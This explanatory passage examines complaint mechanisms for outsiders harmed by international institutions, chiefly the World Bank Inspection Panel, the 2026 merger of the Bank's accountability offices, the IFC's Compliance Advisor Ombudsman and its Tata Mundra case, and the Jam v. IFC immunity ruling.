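# Complaint and redress mechanisms for foreigners harmed by powerful institutions

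## Why outsiders need complaint mechanisms, and how the mechanisms are judged

Complaint and redress mechanisms let people object to an institution's decision and ask for the harm to be put right. Most serve people who belong to the institution, as citizens, members or employees. A smaller number serve affected outsiders, people whom a decision harms but who have no formal say in the body that made it. Outsiders of very different kinds have sought redress through seven channels: the World Bank's Inspection Panel; the complaints office of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's private-sector lender; the Ombudsperson for the UN's terrorism sanctions list; the claims of Haitian cholera victims against the UN; the National Contact Points, government offices that hear complaints about multinational companies under rules of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; investor-state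 arbitration, in which foreign companies bring claims against governments; and the Data Protection Review Court in the United States, which reviews foreigners' complaints about American surveillance. The rise of states and companies with a long lead in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether such a channel could check them too.

Outsiders need a way to complain when, for example, a farmer loses her house and fields to the reservoir behind a dam that her government ordered and a development bank in Washington financed. Villagers in India's Narmada valley were in this position. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald credits their movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, and its allies with winning the World Bank's first complaints office in 1993.

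Without such an office, she can vote against the government that wanted the dam if her country holds free elections, but the people who gain water or electricity from it may well outnumber those who must move. She has no vote at the bank. States govern it through a board with weighted votes, and the major financial powers control that board, as the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) describe in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. The voters who could press those powers live in other countries. Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies are biased against noncitizens, so the elections that make a government responsive at home can work against people abroad. There is also no obvious way to give her a vote. If being affected by a decision were enough, they observe, anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters'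 cartel, and anyone affected by world interest rates could claim one at the US Federal Reserve.

She can also go to court. Judges in her own country may hear a claim against the ministry, if she can find and pay a lawyer. A claim against the bank will probably be blocked by immunity, which stops courts from hearing claims against a state or an international organisation. A foreign construction company might be easier to sue, but a report to the UN Human Rights Council on abuses by business described domestic legal remedies as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and noted that these problems are worse in cross-border cases.

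Her remaining option is diplomacy, in which a government takes up a citizen's grievance with another government or an international organisation. But the government decides whether to do so, and hers signed the loan. Even a more sympathetic government might be too weak, since small, poor countries, as Grant and Keohane note, lack the capacity to hold powerful actors to account systematically. A complaints office lets her put her case to the bank without her government's permission. Critics and defenders disagree over whether such offices restrain power or mainly make it look respectable, partly because they disagree about what accountability means.

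### Answerability and enforcement

Accountability combines answerability, the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to an explanation, with enforcement, the power to penalize a bad decision or change it. Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) presents these as two conditions, that the people holding power to account have information and that they can punish. Grant and Keohane add that both sides must accept the standards and the right of one to judge the other. If the bank publishes a report admitting that it broke its own rules on resettlement, it has answered the farmer. But if nobody can then withhold the bank's money, discipline a manager or order compensation, there is no enforcement, and she is still without a house.

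Accountability also comes after the act. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring someone else's consent. A presidential veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Fear of punishment may deter the next abuse, but the farmer complains only after her fields have flooded.

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power; under the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. In a national election the two groups largely coincide, because citizens both grant the power and live with the results. At the World Bank the groups differ. Grant and Keohane write that senior officials who severely antagonise the US government have to resign, naming the former chief economist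 Joseph Stiglitz, and that this is as it should be under the delegation model. The Bank also speaks of empowering the poor, which belongs to the participation model. Answering to poor people may require the Bank to act differently than answering to the US Treasury Secretary does.

In one variant of their delegation model, the person given power is a trustee who, unlike an employee, may defy the wishes of those who appointed him so long as he carries out the duties of the office. A farmer who complains that the bank broke its own resettlement policy is making a trustee argument. She claims only that the bank's officials should have followed their rules, not that she has a right to decide whether the dam goes ahead. This makes her complaint easier for the bank to accept, but it also means she has no case if a project follows every rule and still ruins her.

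Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are more accountable than private firms, campaign groups or powerful states, a finding that surprised many critics of globalisation. They count seven ways of holding the powerful to account. Superiors can end careers, member states can restrict an organisation or dismiss its head, funders can cut budgets, courts can impose penalties, investors and customers can leave, partner organisations can stop cooperating, and a bad reputation can reduce prestige. Several of these strongly constrain the World Bank, but they make it answer mainly to powerful states. The farmer is not the Bank's manager, member or funder. She can damage its reputation if she finds allies with a wider audience, and she can hope that someone with more power over the Bank acts on her behalf. Such power is an outside lever, meaning a penalty that someone beyond the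 institution's control can impose if it ignores complaints.

Powerful states are harder to hold accountable from outside. Grant and Keohane find that only peer pressure and reputation consistently constrain them. In 2003, France, Germany and Russia could deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq but could not stop it. Grant and Keohane think information is the easiest component of accountability to improve and sanctions are the weakest. They are also wary of simply asking for more accountability. They suggest that the World Bank, after being criticized over big dams, may avoid building any, including some that would do good. This is a fair warning, but it applies more to loud publicity than to a procedure that separates well-founded complaints from the rest.

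### What each kind of body can order

Complaint bodies differ most in what they can make the other side do.

| Body | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Payment, a halt to the conduct, or the annulment of a decision | It needs jurisdiction, and immunity can remove it |
| Arbitral tribunal | Usually money, in an award that national courts can enforce | It hears only parties to whom a treaty or contract gives a claim |
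| Ombudsperson | Usually nothing; the office investigates and recommends | The institution can often decline the recommendation |
| Compliance review | Nothing; it finds whether the institution broke its own policies and caused harm | Management usually drafts the response |
| Mediation, or dispute resolution | Nothing; the parties write their own agreement | Either side can walk away, and nobody rules on fault |

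A body that cannot give orders can be the better choice. A mediator can help the farmer obtain replacement land or a road to the new village, which a judge who can only award damages might not give her, and she need not prove that anyone broke a rule. However, she gives up the chance of an official finding of fault. A compliance review may find the bank at fault, but she then depends on the bank for any action that follows.

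A mechanism's name is a poor guide to how it works. The IFC's office is called the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, and it conducts compliance reviews and mediation as well as giving advice. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch of the US government, not the judiciary. A company can give its complaints desk any name, but the United Nations, in its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), holds that a company cannot legitimately be the sole judge of complaints against itself. It therefore recommends that company-level bodies seek agreed solutions and leave any judging to an independent third party.

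### The criteria in Principle 31, and what the World Bank's task force changed

The Guiding Principles are the UN's standard on how states and companies should prevent and remedy business-related abuses. They cover non-judicial grievance mechanisms, which are bodies other than courts that receive complaints and seek a finding, a settlement or a remedy. Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for judging these mechanisms. The first seven apply to all of them, and the eighth applies only to those that companies help to run.

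| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do its intended users trust it, and does something stop the parties from interfering with it? |
| Accessible | Do those users know it exists, and does it help people who face barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal? |
| Predictable | Does it follow a known procedure, with rough times for each stage and clarity about possible outcomes? |
| Equitable | Can complainants get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms? |
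| Transparent | Does it keep the parties informed and publish enough about its performance to earn confidence? |
| Rights-compatible | Do its outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights? |
| A source of continuous learning | Does it use past complaints to improve itself and prevent further harm? |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Did the company consult users on the design, and does it settle complaints by talking? |

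The UN text also warns that a badly designed mechanism can make people who already feel powerless feel even more so.

In September 2025 the World Bank Group's boards, which were considering whether to merge their three complaints offices, appointed an independent task force to advise them. In *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (2026), a draft for public consultation, the World Bank Group task force graded the three against an altered version of Principle 31. (The boards approved the merger on 8 June 2026, the World Bank (2026) announced; the existing offices carry on under their own rules for now.)

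The task force found similar accessibility problems at all three. People often do not know that the Bank has money in the project that harmed them. Many read little or have no computer, and nobody has explained to them how the several complaint routes differ. Even an online search for how to complain about a World Bank project can give different answers depending on the wording. Complainants have to get past these obstacles before anyone considers the merits of their case.

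The task force dropped two criteria. Removing "engagement and dialogue" changed little, because the UN had reserved it for company-level bodies and investigations are meant to find facts. Removing rights-compatibility matters more. The task force reasoned that compliance reviews already test whether the Bank correctly applied its environmental and social policies, which deal with rights in various ways, and that mediated agreements must respect national law and those policies. But where the Bank's policies fall short of human rights law, the revised list would miss a gap that the original criterion would expose.

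It then added a criterion, contribution to remedial action, which measures how far the mechanism helps to repair harm, in single cases or across the system. The addition exposes a weakness in the UN's list, which is mostly about procedure. Suppose the farmer hears of the complaints office, gets help with her claim, receives regular updates and a decision on time, and reads a published finding that the bank wronged her. The bank then rewrites its manual so that the mistake does not recur. The office has done well on nearly every criterion, but the farmer still has no land. A strict reader could fail the office on rights-compatibility, since human rights law includes a right to an effective remedy, but Principle 31 does not state that explicitly.

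The task force judged the three offices effective overall, but had reservations, mostly about the Inspection Panel and its sister mediation service. One complainant told the task force they were substantially frustrated after a Panel investigation because the plan that followed left the communities' most serious concerns unresolved. *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints*, written for Down To Earth by legal academics who helped set up the Panel, cites a finding of non-compliance over a coal-fired power plant in India that was ignored. The Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* goes further and describes a "persistent inability to deliver remedy". The Center's campaigners are advocates, and the task force looked at nine cases without attempting a formal evaluation, so none of this gives a failure rate. Even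 the new criterion is modest, because it credits a mechanism for contributing to a remedy. The task force accepts that these offices do not provide remedies themselves.

### Five questions for every case

Principle 31 is useful for improving an existing office. It is less useful for comparing a sanctions ombudsperson with an arbitral tribunal, or for identifying where a complaint fails. Five simpler questions work better for those purposes: who may complain, who decides, what evidence the decider sees, whether the result is binding, and who pays.

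Rules on who may complain can block a claim before anyone considers its merits. Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a case over a dam, but they generally don't let the villagers living below it bring one. Deadlines and requirements to write to the institution first can also block claims from people without advisers.

Who decides complaints depends partly on who makes the appointments. The Bretton Woods Project quotes Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, on the merged World Bank office. He argues that its compliance unit will be independent only if the board appoints the unit, the unit reports only to the board, and management has no say in its work. These conditions would protect the unit from the staff it investigates, but not from the states on the board, some of which borrowed for the projects in dispute.

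The institution usually holds most of the evidence. When a farmer complains about a project financed by a bank, for example, the bank has the loan file, the resettlement survey and the engineers' warnings, while she has her own account and perhaps some photographs. It therefore matters whether the person or body deciding the complaint can demand the files or only request them, since the institution can refuse a request. In sanctions and surveillance cases, the complainant may never see the material against her, so the decider may be the only one outside the institution who can examine it.

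Institutions sometimes act on a recommendation that does not bind them, and a court can issue a binding judgment that nobody carries out. The people who run an institution may also keep the power to make the final decision. In September 2026, two advocates wrote in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* that the World Bank Group's board had overruled the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, a step they called unprecedented.

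Handling a complaint and repairing the harm are paid for separately. The World Bank Group's three offices had a combined budget of about $25 million in the 2026 fiscal year, for about 60 open cases, according to the task force's figures. The African Development Bank ran its own office on $0.9 million, with 24 cases open. None of that money goes to the people who complain. Any compensation has to come from the bank, the borrowing government or the company that built the project, and each has reason to say the others should pay. If a further loan covers the cost, taxpayers in the complainants' own country repay it.

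## The World Bank Inspection Panel

Development banks began hearing complaints from the people they harm because of a dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India. In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the dam and its canal. The reservoir threatened the homes of at least 100,000 people in 245 villages. Many were Adivasis, members of India's tribal peoples, who had a weak claim to replacement land because they held no formal title to the land they farmed. The Narmada Bachao Andolan organised marches and hunger strikes, and its allies abroad took the case to the governments that fund the Bank.

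In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a former US congressman who had run the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review of the project. Morse's team reported in June 1992 that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and that under the conditions of the time India could not properly resettle everyone the dam would displace. They advised the Bank to step back. That October the Board of Executive Directors, which represents the member states, voted to continue while India met a list of conditions, over the objections of the United States, Germany and Japan. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993 and carried on building with its own money.

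The Morse review showed that Bank staff could ignore the Bank's rules for years when nobody independent was checking. Campaigners took this finding to the US Congress, which must authorise the American contribution to the International Development Association, the arm of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries. Barney Frank, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, made the money depend on a complaints body and a more open information policy. Congress then authorised two years of the contribution instead of the usual three, which left it able to withhold the third year's money while the Bank carried out the reforms. The Board adopted the resolution creating the Inspection Panel on 22 September 1993. The political scientist Susan Park credits the United States with pressing other development banks to make the same reform.

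The Panel was created too late to help the Narmada villagers, because the Bank no longer had an active loan for the dam. The Panel also had opponents inside the Bank. Schäfer, writing for the Bretton Woods Project, argues that management and several member states never fully accepted it.

### How a request moves through the Panel

The Panel has three members, whom the Board appoints for a single term and who may not work for the Bank afterwards. They judge the Bank's conduct, not that of the borrowing government or its contractors, so people who complain must connect their loss to something Bank staff did or failed to do, such as approving a resettlement plan that left out tenant farmers. A complaint, which the Panel calls a request for inspection, goes through eight steps, and someone can stop or weaken it at each one.

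| Step | What happens | Who can stop or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Two or more people in the borrowing country claim that a breach by the Bank has seriously harmed them or is likely to, and show that they have raised it with Bank staff | The Panel, which can decline to register it |
| Management's response | Bank staff have 21 working days to reply | Management has no veto, but it can dispute admissibility or promise to fix the problem |
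| Recommendation | The Panel advises the Board whether to investigate, usually after a visit | The Panel, if it advises against |
| Authorisation | The Board accepts or rejects the Panel's advice | The Board |
| Offer of mediation | The Dispute Resolution Service invites the requesters and the borrower to talks | Either side, by declining; an agreement ends the case without an investigation |
| Investigation | The Panel reads the Bank's files, interviews staff and visits the project | The borrower, whose consent the Panel needs for a visit |
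| Action plan | Management proposes measures in answer to the findings, and the Board approves them | Management, which writes the plan; the borrower, whose agreement many measures need; the Board |
| Verification | In some higher-risk cases the Panel checks whether management has carried out the plan | The Board, which decides on the Panel's proposal to verify |

Getting the Board to authorise an investigation was the hardest step in the early years. Directors from borrowing countries saw an investigation as a judgment on their governments, and in the 1990s the Board refused or narrowed several that the Panel had recommended. In 1999 the directors agreed to stop debating the merits of a complaint before it was investigated, and approval has since become more routine. In April 2026 the Panel announced that the Board had followed its advice to open an investigation into a cyclone recovery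 project in Mozambique and to close a complaint about an emission-reductions project in East Kalimantan, Indonesia.

The Board nonetheless decides how far the Panel's mandate extends. Management recently objected when the Panel accepted a cross-border complaint, and again when it accepted one from people who had not contacted Bank staff within the required time. According to the World Bank Group task force, such disputes have reached the Board, and the directors have told the Panel how to interpret its mandate. The Panel can therefore hear more people only if the directors allow it, and some of those directors represent the governments that borrowed the money.

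The action plan has a different weakness. The Panel can find that the Bank consulted nobody before clearing a village, but it cannot recommend a remedy. Management, whose staff broke the rules, writes the plan. Most of the measures that matter to villagers, such as new land or a clean well, need the borrower's agreement because they happen on its territory, so a government that resents the complaint can keep them out of the plan. Verification does not fix this because it covers only the actions that management and the borrower have agreed to.

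### What the Board changed in 2020 and 2025

The Board revised the procedure in March 2020, after a dispute covered in Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*. Accountability Counsel, a San Francisco group that helps communities bring such complaints, lists mediation for public-sector projects, a longer filing period and more oversight of action plans among the gains. Previously the Panel had to reject complaints once the Bank had closed the loan or paid out nearly all of it. People can now file until 15 months after closing, which helps when the damage appears only after a road opens or a reservoir fills.

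The mediators work in the Dispute Resolution Service, which the Board placed beside the Panel in a new body, the World Bank Accountability Mechanism. The Bank's president nominates the secretary who heads the Mechanism, and the Board makes the appointment. The World Bank (2020) stressed that the secretary would report to the Board and be independent of management, and that the Panel would keep control of its investigations. However, the president, who chooses the candidate for secretary, is also the head of management.

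Mediation also comes late, because people cannot ask for it until the Panel has found signs of a serious breach and the Board has authorised an investigation. The service then has 30 working days to offer it. The task force thinks this is the wrong order, since people who have just learned that the Panel found grounds to investigate may reasonably expect more from an investigation than from talks. A farmer who only wants a replacement field must still first make a case about the Bank's breaches.

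The talks last at most 12 months, or 18 with an extension, and if they fail the case goes back to the Panel automatically. In two cases that the task force studied closely, the deadline pushed the parties to agree but left some issues open, so they kept negotiating for months afterwards. One concerned roads and other city works in Kampala, and the other concerned the Nachtigal hydropower project in Cameroon, where the service mediated jointly with the complaints offices of the International Finance Corporation and the African Development Bank. The service monitors an agreement only if both sides want it to. The task force found the early results generally constructive, though the service had only four open cases, two of them in monitoring.

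When the 2020 reforms passed, Kristen Genovese of the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations predicted that campaigners would be "back to the drawing board in a few years". An external team reviewed the system in 2024 and advised the Board to simplify the conditions for admitting a request. In 2025 the Board replaced its two 2020 resolutions with one but left the conditions unchanged. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Announces Changes to its Accountability System* (2025) listed other matters from the 2024 review that were still unresolved, including more openness about mediation, a stronger role for the Panel in monitoring, and more effort to tell affected communities that they can complain.

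### Two road projects

One of the Bank's strongest reactions to a request concerned the road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in western Uganda. The Bank was paying to upgrade the road as part of a $265 million transport project, and the government had hired a Chinese contractor. Villagers first wrote to the Panel in December 2014, and in September 2015 they sent the request that the Panel registered that month and went on to investigate. They reported that road workers had sexually abused underage girls and made some of them pregnant, that women on the crew faced harassment, and that dust, speeding lorries and poor compensation for land had harmed the villages. The Bank suspended payments for the road in October and cancelled the whole project in December, before the Panel had reported.

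In a report completed in August 2016, the Panel found that Bank staff had failed to assess the risks of bringing a large male workforce into a poor rural area and had supervised the work badly. The same month the Bank stopped new lending to Uganda, citing weak enforcement of environmental and social safeguards among its reasons. It also financed an emergency programme to support the girls, issued guidance for projects that bring in outside workers, and set up an expert group on gender-based violence.

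The Bank cancelled the project while the Panel was still at work, so the Panel's finding of fault cannot have caused the cancellation. The accusation of child abuse on a Bank-funded site probably did, because it threatened the Bank's standing with every government that pays into it, and the Bank could stop payment without anyone's consent. The Panel's later findings did more to change the Bank's general practice. Cancellation also had a drawback for the villagers, because the Bank lost much of its leverage over the government once it stopped paying. The task force describes the same difficulty at the International Finance Corporation, which has little leverage over companies it no longer finances.

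In Bolivia the response has been much slower. In January 2023 the Panel registered a request about the Santa Cruz Road Corridor Connector Project, which runs between San Ignacio and San José, and its investigation found that the Bank had breached its policies. Management was still carrying out the action plan when the task force published its draft in March 2026. The task force also found that requesters there were unsure how the Panel differed from the Grievance Redress Service, a complaints desk that Bank management runs.

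The Ugandan villagers alleged harm that the Bank could not be seen to tolerate, and the Bank could act on it alone. Most complaints are more like the Bolivian one. They concern problems that rarely make news abroad, and fixing them requires a government to act over several years, which the Panel has little power to make it do.

### The record, and the task force's assessment

People had sent the Panel 186 requests by May 2026, an average of fewer than six a year since it opened in 1994, and only a minority led to an investigation. In the 2026 fiscal year it had ten open cases, a budget of $5.36 million and ten staff of its own. The complaint office of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a much smaller lender, had 31 open cases and a budget of $3.3 million. The task force, citing the 2024 review, confirms that the Panel receives relatively few cases for the size of the Bank's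 portfolio compared with similar offices.

The number of requests is a poor measure of how many people the Bank's projects have harmed, because the task force's findings suggest that other factors keep it low. Borrowers have no duty to tell people living near a project that the Panel exists, and the Panel's conditions for admitting a request are more complex and restrictive than those of comparable offices. The Panel also cannot open a case by itself, which the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls a significant gap. This gap matters most where the harm is worst, since people who fear the police or the project's guards are the least likely to sign a request.

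The task force's March 2026 draft found that both complainants and Bank staff generally regard the Panel's investigations as fair. The Panel usually finishes on time, and some of the managers it has investigated acknowledge that its work is highly professional. Several cases have led the Bank to refine how it manages environmental and social harm. The task force attributed the Panel's weaknesses to its mandate. The Board must approve each investigation, the Panel may not recommend a remedy, and its power to verify action plans is narrower than that of comparable offices. Some of these limits date from the 1993 resolution, and other development banks, which created their offices later, have since moved beyond them.

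The Panel defends part of this design. It regards itself as a mechanism of "last resort" and thinks people should first try the alternatives and give management a chance to respond. It also warns that if the Board relaxed that condition, the Panel could be flooded with cases that the Grievance Redress Service now handles. The argument has some force, because Bank staff can sometimes fix a blocked path or a late payment in weeks, while an investigation takes far longer and ends in a plan that management still has to write.

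The task force nevertheless rejects the case for treating the Panel as a last resort. It argues that the Panel is not one in practice, because requesters can already leave another grievance process whenever they like, and that comparable offices, with the partial exception of the Asian Development Bank's, no longer work that way. It takes the Grievance Redress Service's large caseload as evidence that many people are willing to take their problems to management and would continue to do so. The Panel also spent on average 10 to 15 per cent less than its budget between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, which suggests it could handle more requests. However, the Grievance Redress Service's caseload is weaker evidence of how well complainants fare there. The task force wants the service to be more open about its cases and to find out whether complainants are satisfied.

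In the draft, the task force weighs the cost of the three offices against their benefits, which include supporting the Bank's reputation and its legal immunities. A bank with a complaints office has a better answer to a judge or legislator who asks why nobody can sue it. This gives the Bank a reason to keep the Panel that does not depend on how much the Panel helps the people who complain, though it does not make the Panel a sham.

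### The merger of the three offices

The World Bank Group considered having a single complaints office when it created the Panel in 1992–93 and again in 1996–98, before it opened the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) for its private-sector arms in 1999. The idea returned under the Bank's current president, Ajay Banga, who has been merging public and private operations, including the staff who manage environmental and social risk. The task force found no crisis at any of the three offices and no urgent need to combine them. It still saw an opportunity, because more projects may mix public and private money, and the people they harm should not have to work out which office handles their complaint.

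Campaigners doubted that a merger was needed. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* quotes its policy director, Stephanie Amoako, who asked whether integration would improve outcomes when the existing offices were generally working well. In comments sent in April, the Bank Information Center commended the task force's analysis and argued that effective complaints offices mattered more than ever while the World Bank Group was combining its public and private work. Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups issued in late May, days before the boards voted, was harsher. It complained that the task force's final report was still secret and denied that the groups broadly supported the most far-reaching option, which would abolish the Panel as a separate body. According to the Bretton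 Woods Project, the public saw the final report only after the boards had approved the merger on 8 June. The groups therefore could not check before the vote what had changed since the draft they had commented on.

The boards have promised that nobody will lose protection. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank pledges 'no regression' as it weighs accountability overhaul* (2025) reported that Parameswaran Iyer, who represents India on the World Bank's board, pledged "No dilution, no regression" to campaigners in October 2025. The World Bank Group's *Move Creates One Integrated WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (2026) repeats the principle and gives the new office the functions of compliance, dispute resolution and advice.

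Non-regression is hard to apply because the two offices start from different rules. The CAO has simpler conditions for complaints than the Panel. Unlike the Panel, it can open investigations itself and recommends remedies. A merged office would have to raise the Panel's standard, lower the CAO's or keep both. Keeping both would technically honour the promise of non-regression, but it would leave people harmed by a public project worse off than those harmed by a private one. The Bank Information Center asks the boards to match the CAO's policy at a minimum, and would count the loss of any of the provisions it lists as regression.

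The first test was whether civil society would take part in choosing the new head, as the task force had recommended. Formal independence means little if management's favoured candidate gets the job. The CAO's policy had for years given civil society representatives a place on its selection committee, and more than 50 organisations asked the board to keep to that standard, according to the Bretton Woods Project.

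The Bank Information Center reported that the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned after the World Bank Group's board rejected her office's findings on microfinance lending in Cambodia. The boards then temporarily put Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, in charge of the CAO as well from 2 August (CAO, 2026). Sabine Bernabè, who heads the group's evaluation department, took over the Dispute Resolution Service on 20 July, also temporarily (World Bank, 2026). The offices still had separate rules, but the Panel and the CAO now shared a head, and the policy for the merged body had not yet been written.

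Under the terms in CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026), the permanent director general answers to the boards and not to management, serves one non-renewable five-year term, and may not work for the group afterwards. Without the prospect of another term or another job at the Bank, the director general has less reason to please it. The boards chose Um Woo-chong on 4 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). He takes office on 18 January 2027. Um spent about three decades at the Asian Development Bank and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024, so he knows how a bank's management responds to complaints. Campaigners who wanted someone from outside development banks may find this background less reassuring.

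The policy that he will apply at the merged office was still in development on 1 October, according to Ian Salvaña's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), published that day by the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Salvaña also pointed to another process that could matter as much. The International Finance Corporation and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risk, are rewriting the environmental and social standards that their clients must meet. A compliance review can only test conduct against the standards in force, so if the new standards demand less, the office could keep every power it inherits and still find fewer breaches. Until the boards adopt the new policy, the Panel continues to take requests under the 2025 resolution, including one about the Msimbazi river basin project in Tanzania, which it registered in June.

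## The International Finance Corporation's complaints office and Jam v. IFC

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to private companies in developing countries and buys shares in them, mostly for projects that could not raise the money elsewhere on reasonable terms. In 2018 it provided about $23 billion. Companies that receive IFC money promise to meet its performance standards on matters such as pollution, land and consultation, which are usually stricter than local law. People who live beside an IFC-financed factory are not parties to that contract, so they depend on the IFC to enforce it if the company breaks its promises. If the IFC does nothing, they can complain to its Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO).

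CAO's procedure gives complainants more choice than the Inspection Panel's does, and it gives directors less chance to stop a case.

| Stage | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Two or more people, who must already have raised the problem with Bank staff | Any person or group that a project affects or may affect, without going to the IFC first |
| Investigation | Needs a request and the Board's approval | CAO decides, and can start a case without a complaint |
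| Mediation | Only after the Board has authorised an investigation | Near the start, if both sides agree |
| Findings | Breach and harm, without recommendations | Breach and harm, with recommended remedies |
| Follow-up | Verifies some action plans, if the Board agrees | Monitors action plans and mediated agreements |

In its comments on the merger of the two offices, CAO (2026) asked that any common policy adopt the stronger version of such rules. The World Bank Group task force noted that companies are not required to tell their neighbours that CAO exists, and that people who have been through a compliance case are less satisfied with its speed than with anything else CAO does. The IFC's management still writes the action plan that follows an investigation. In 2013 CAO described itself as "neither a court of appeal nor a legal enforcement mechanism".

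### The fishing families at Mundra

The table above gives CAO's rules under the policy in force since 2021. CAO's case about a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat fell under older guidelines, which let it report breaches and monitor the IFC's response. The case ended after 14 years without a remedy. In 2008, when about 400 million Indians had no electricity, the IFC lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power Limited, a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power, to help build a 4,150-megawatt plant near the port of Mundra. The plant takes in seawater for cooling through one channel and releases it, warmer, through another. Families from the Wagher community, a Muslim minority, live in tents for eight or nine months a year at Tragadi and Kotadi, two fishing harbours close to these channels. They catch and dry fish there and go home for the monsoon.

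In June 2011 their association, Machimar Adhikar Sangharsh Sangathan, complained to CAO that the project was driving people from their fishing and drying sites, destroying mangroves, and damaging the water and air. In a 2012 statement carried by Business Standard, Tata Power called the plant "fully compliant on all environmental and social norms". CAO's mediators visited twice in 2011. The complainants then asked for a compliance review instead, according to CAO's case page, *India*.

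In an audit published that October, CAO (2013) upheld key parts of the complaint. Its most important finding was that nobody had collected basic social data on the families who lived at the harbours for part of the year. The IFC had accepted the company's assessments anyway, and several other failures followed. The company consulted the families too late and to little effect. The IFC could not ensure that its standard on land and displacement was properly applied, despite signs that households had lost both their homes and their income. Without a record of how people lived before the plant opened, it would also be hard to establish later what they had lost because of it.

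The audit found technical failures too. Projections showed the warm water spreading for kilometres into the shallow gulf, and the IFC had not ensured that the cooling system would meet its guidelines. The company had not classed the local air as already degraded, a classification that would have barred any net increase in soot or sulphur dioxide. CAO acknowledged that IFC staff had worked hard, visiting the site at least nine times and doing more supervision than their procedures required. But the company had worded its commitments in ways that made them difficult to check, and staff who trusted the company did not treat the families' concerns as possible breaches.

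### An action plan made of studies

The IFC's first response contained no plan for dealing with the harm. Accountability Counsel (2013) objected in a letter to the World Bank Group's president, who had approved that response. CAO also reported to the president at the time, so the same person oversaw the investigators and approved management's response to them. CAO now reports to the boards. Two weeks after the letter, the IFC's chief executive, Cai (2013), attached an action plan to *Statement by Jin-Yong Cai regarding CAO Audit of Tata Mundra* and wrote that the company was responding to the fishing communities' concerns. The following year IFC (2014) welcomed the audit's "good practice suggestions", although the audit had found breaches.

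Under the plan, the company would commission studies of air quality, fish, marine life, health and household incomes, and would take remedial measures if they showed adverse effects. Relief therefore depended on new proof of harm, and the company accused of causing that harm would pay for the studies. In 2015 CAO said that, given its findings, the response should be quicker, involve the families and explicitly aim to repair the harm.

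CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) describes a survey of 21 villages that recorded living conditions after the plant opened but did not measure how the plant had changed them. A livelihood plan covered only 24 of the fishers who work the shore on foot with nets. The company had planned to study the area's combined industrial pollution only if it expanded the plant. It never did, and CAO found no sign that anyone carried out the study. CAO concluded that the IFC had met most of its commitments but that doing so had not resolved the breaches, so the IFC's plan was inadequate even where the IFC followed it.

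The Asian Development Bank had also financed the plant, and its compliance panel found in 2015 that the bank had broken its own safeguard policies. The bank's board approved remedial actions, but in September 2018 the panel still reported significant gaps, especially in access to the fishing grounds. Coastal Gujarat repaid the IFC's loan early that same month.

### The Supreme Court and the immunity statute of 1945

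Meanwhile, in 2015, a group of farmers and fishermen living near the plant, along with a local village, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They claimed negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. They relied on CAO's audit, which gave them an official account of the IFC's failures that they could hardly have put together themselves.

The IFC answered that American courts could not hear the case. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 grants international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments had almost complete immunity. In 1952 the State Department began to support immunity only for a government's sovereign acts, such as passing laws, and not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote that distinction into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The IFC argued that "same" meant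 the immunity governments had in 1945, while the plaintiffs argued that it meant the immunity governments have today. The lower courts followed a 1998 precedent and ruled for the IFC.

On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to one, with one justice not taking part. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, begins with the wording of the 1945 Act. Congress could have written "absolute immunity" or named a date, but did neither. Roberts compared the phrase with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave all citizens the "same right" to make contracts and own property as white citizens had. Nobody reads that as fixing those rights as they stood in 1866. He also relied on an old rule of interpretation, under which a statute that refers to another by its title adopts that text as it stood at the time, but one that refers to a general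 body of law follows that law as it changes. The State Department had taken the same view of the Act since the 1970s.

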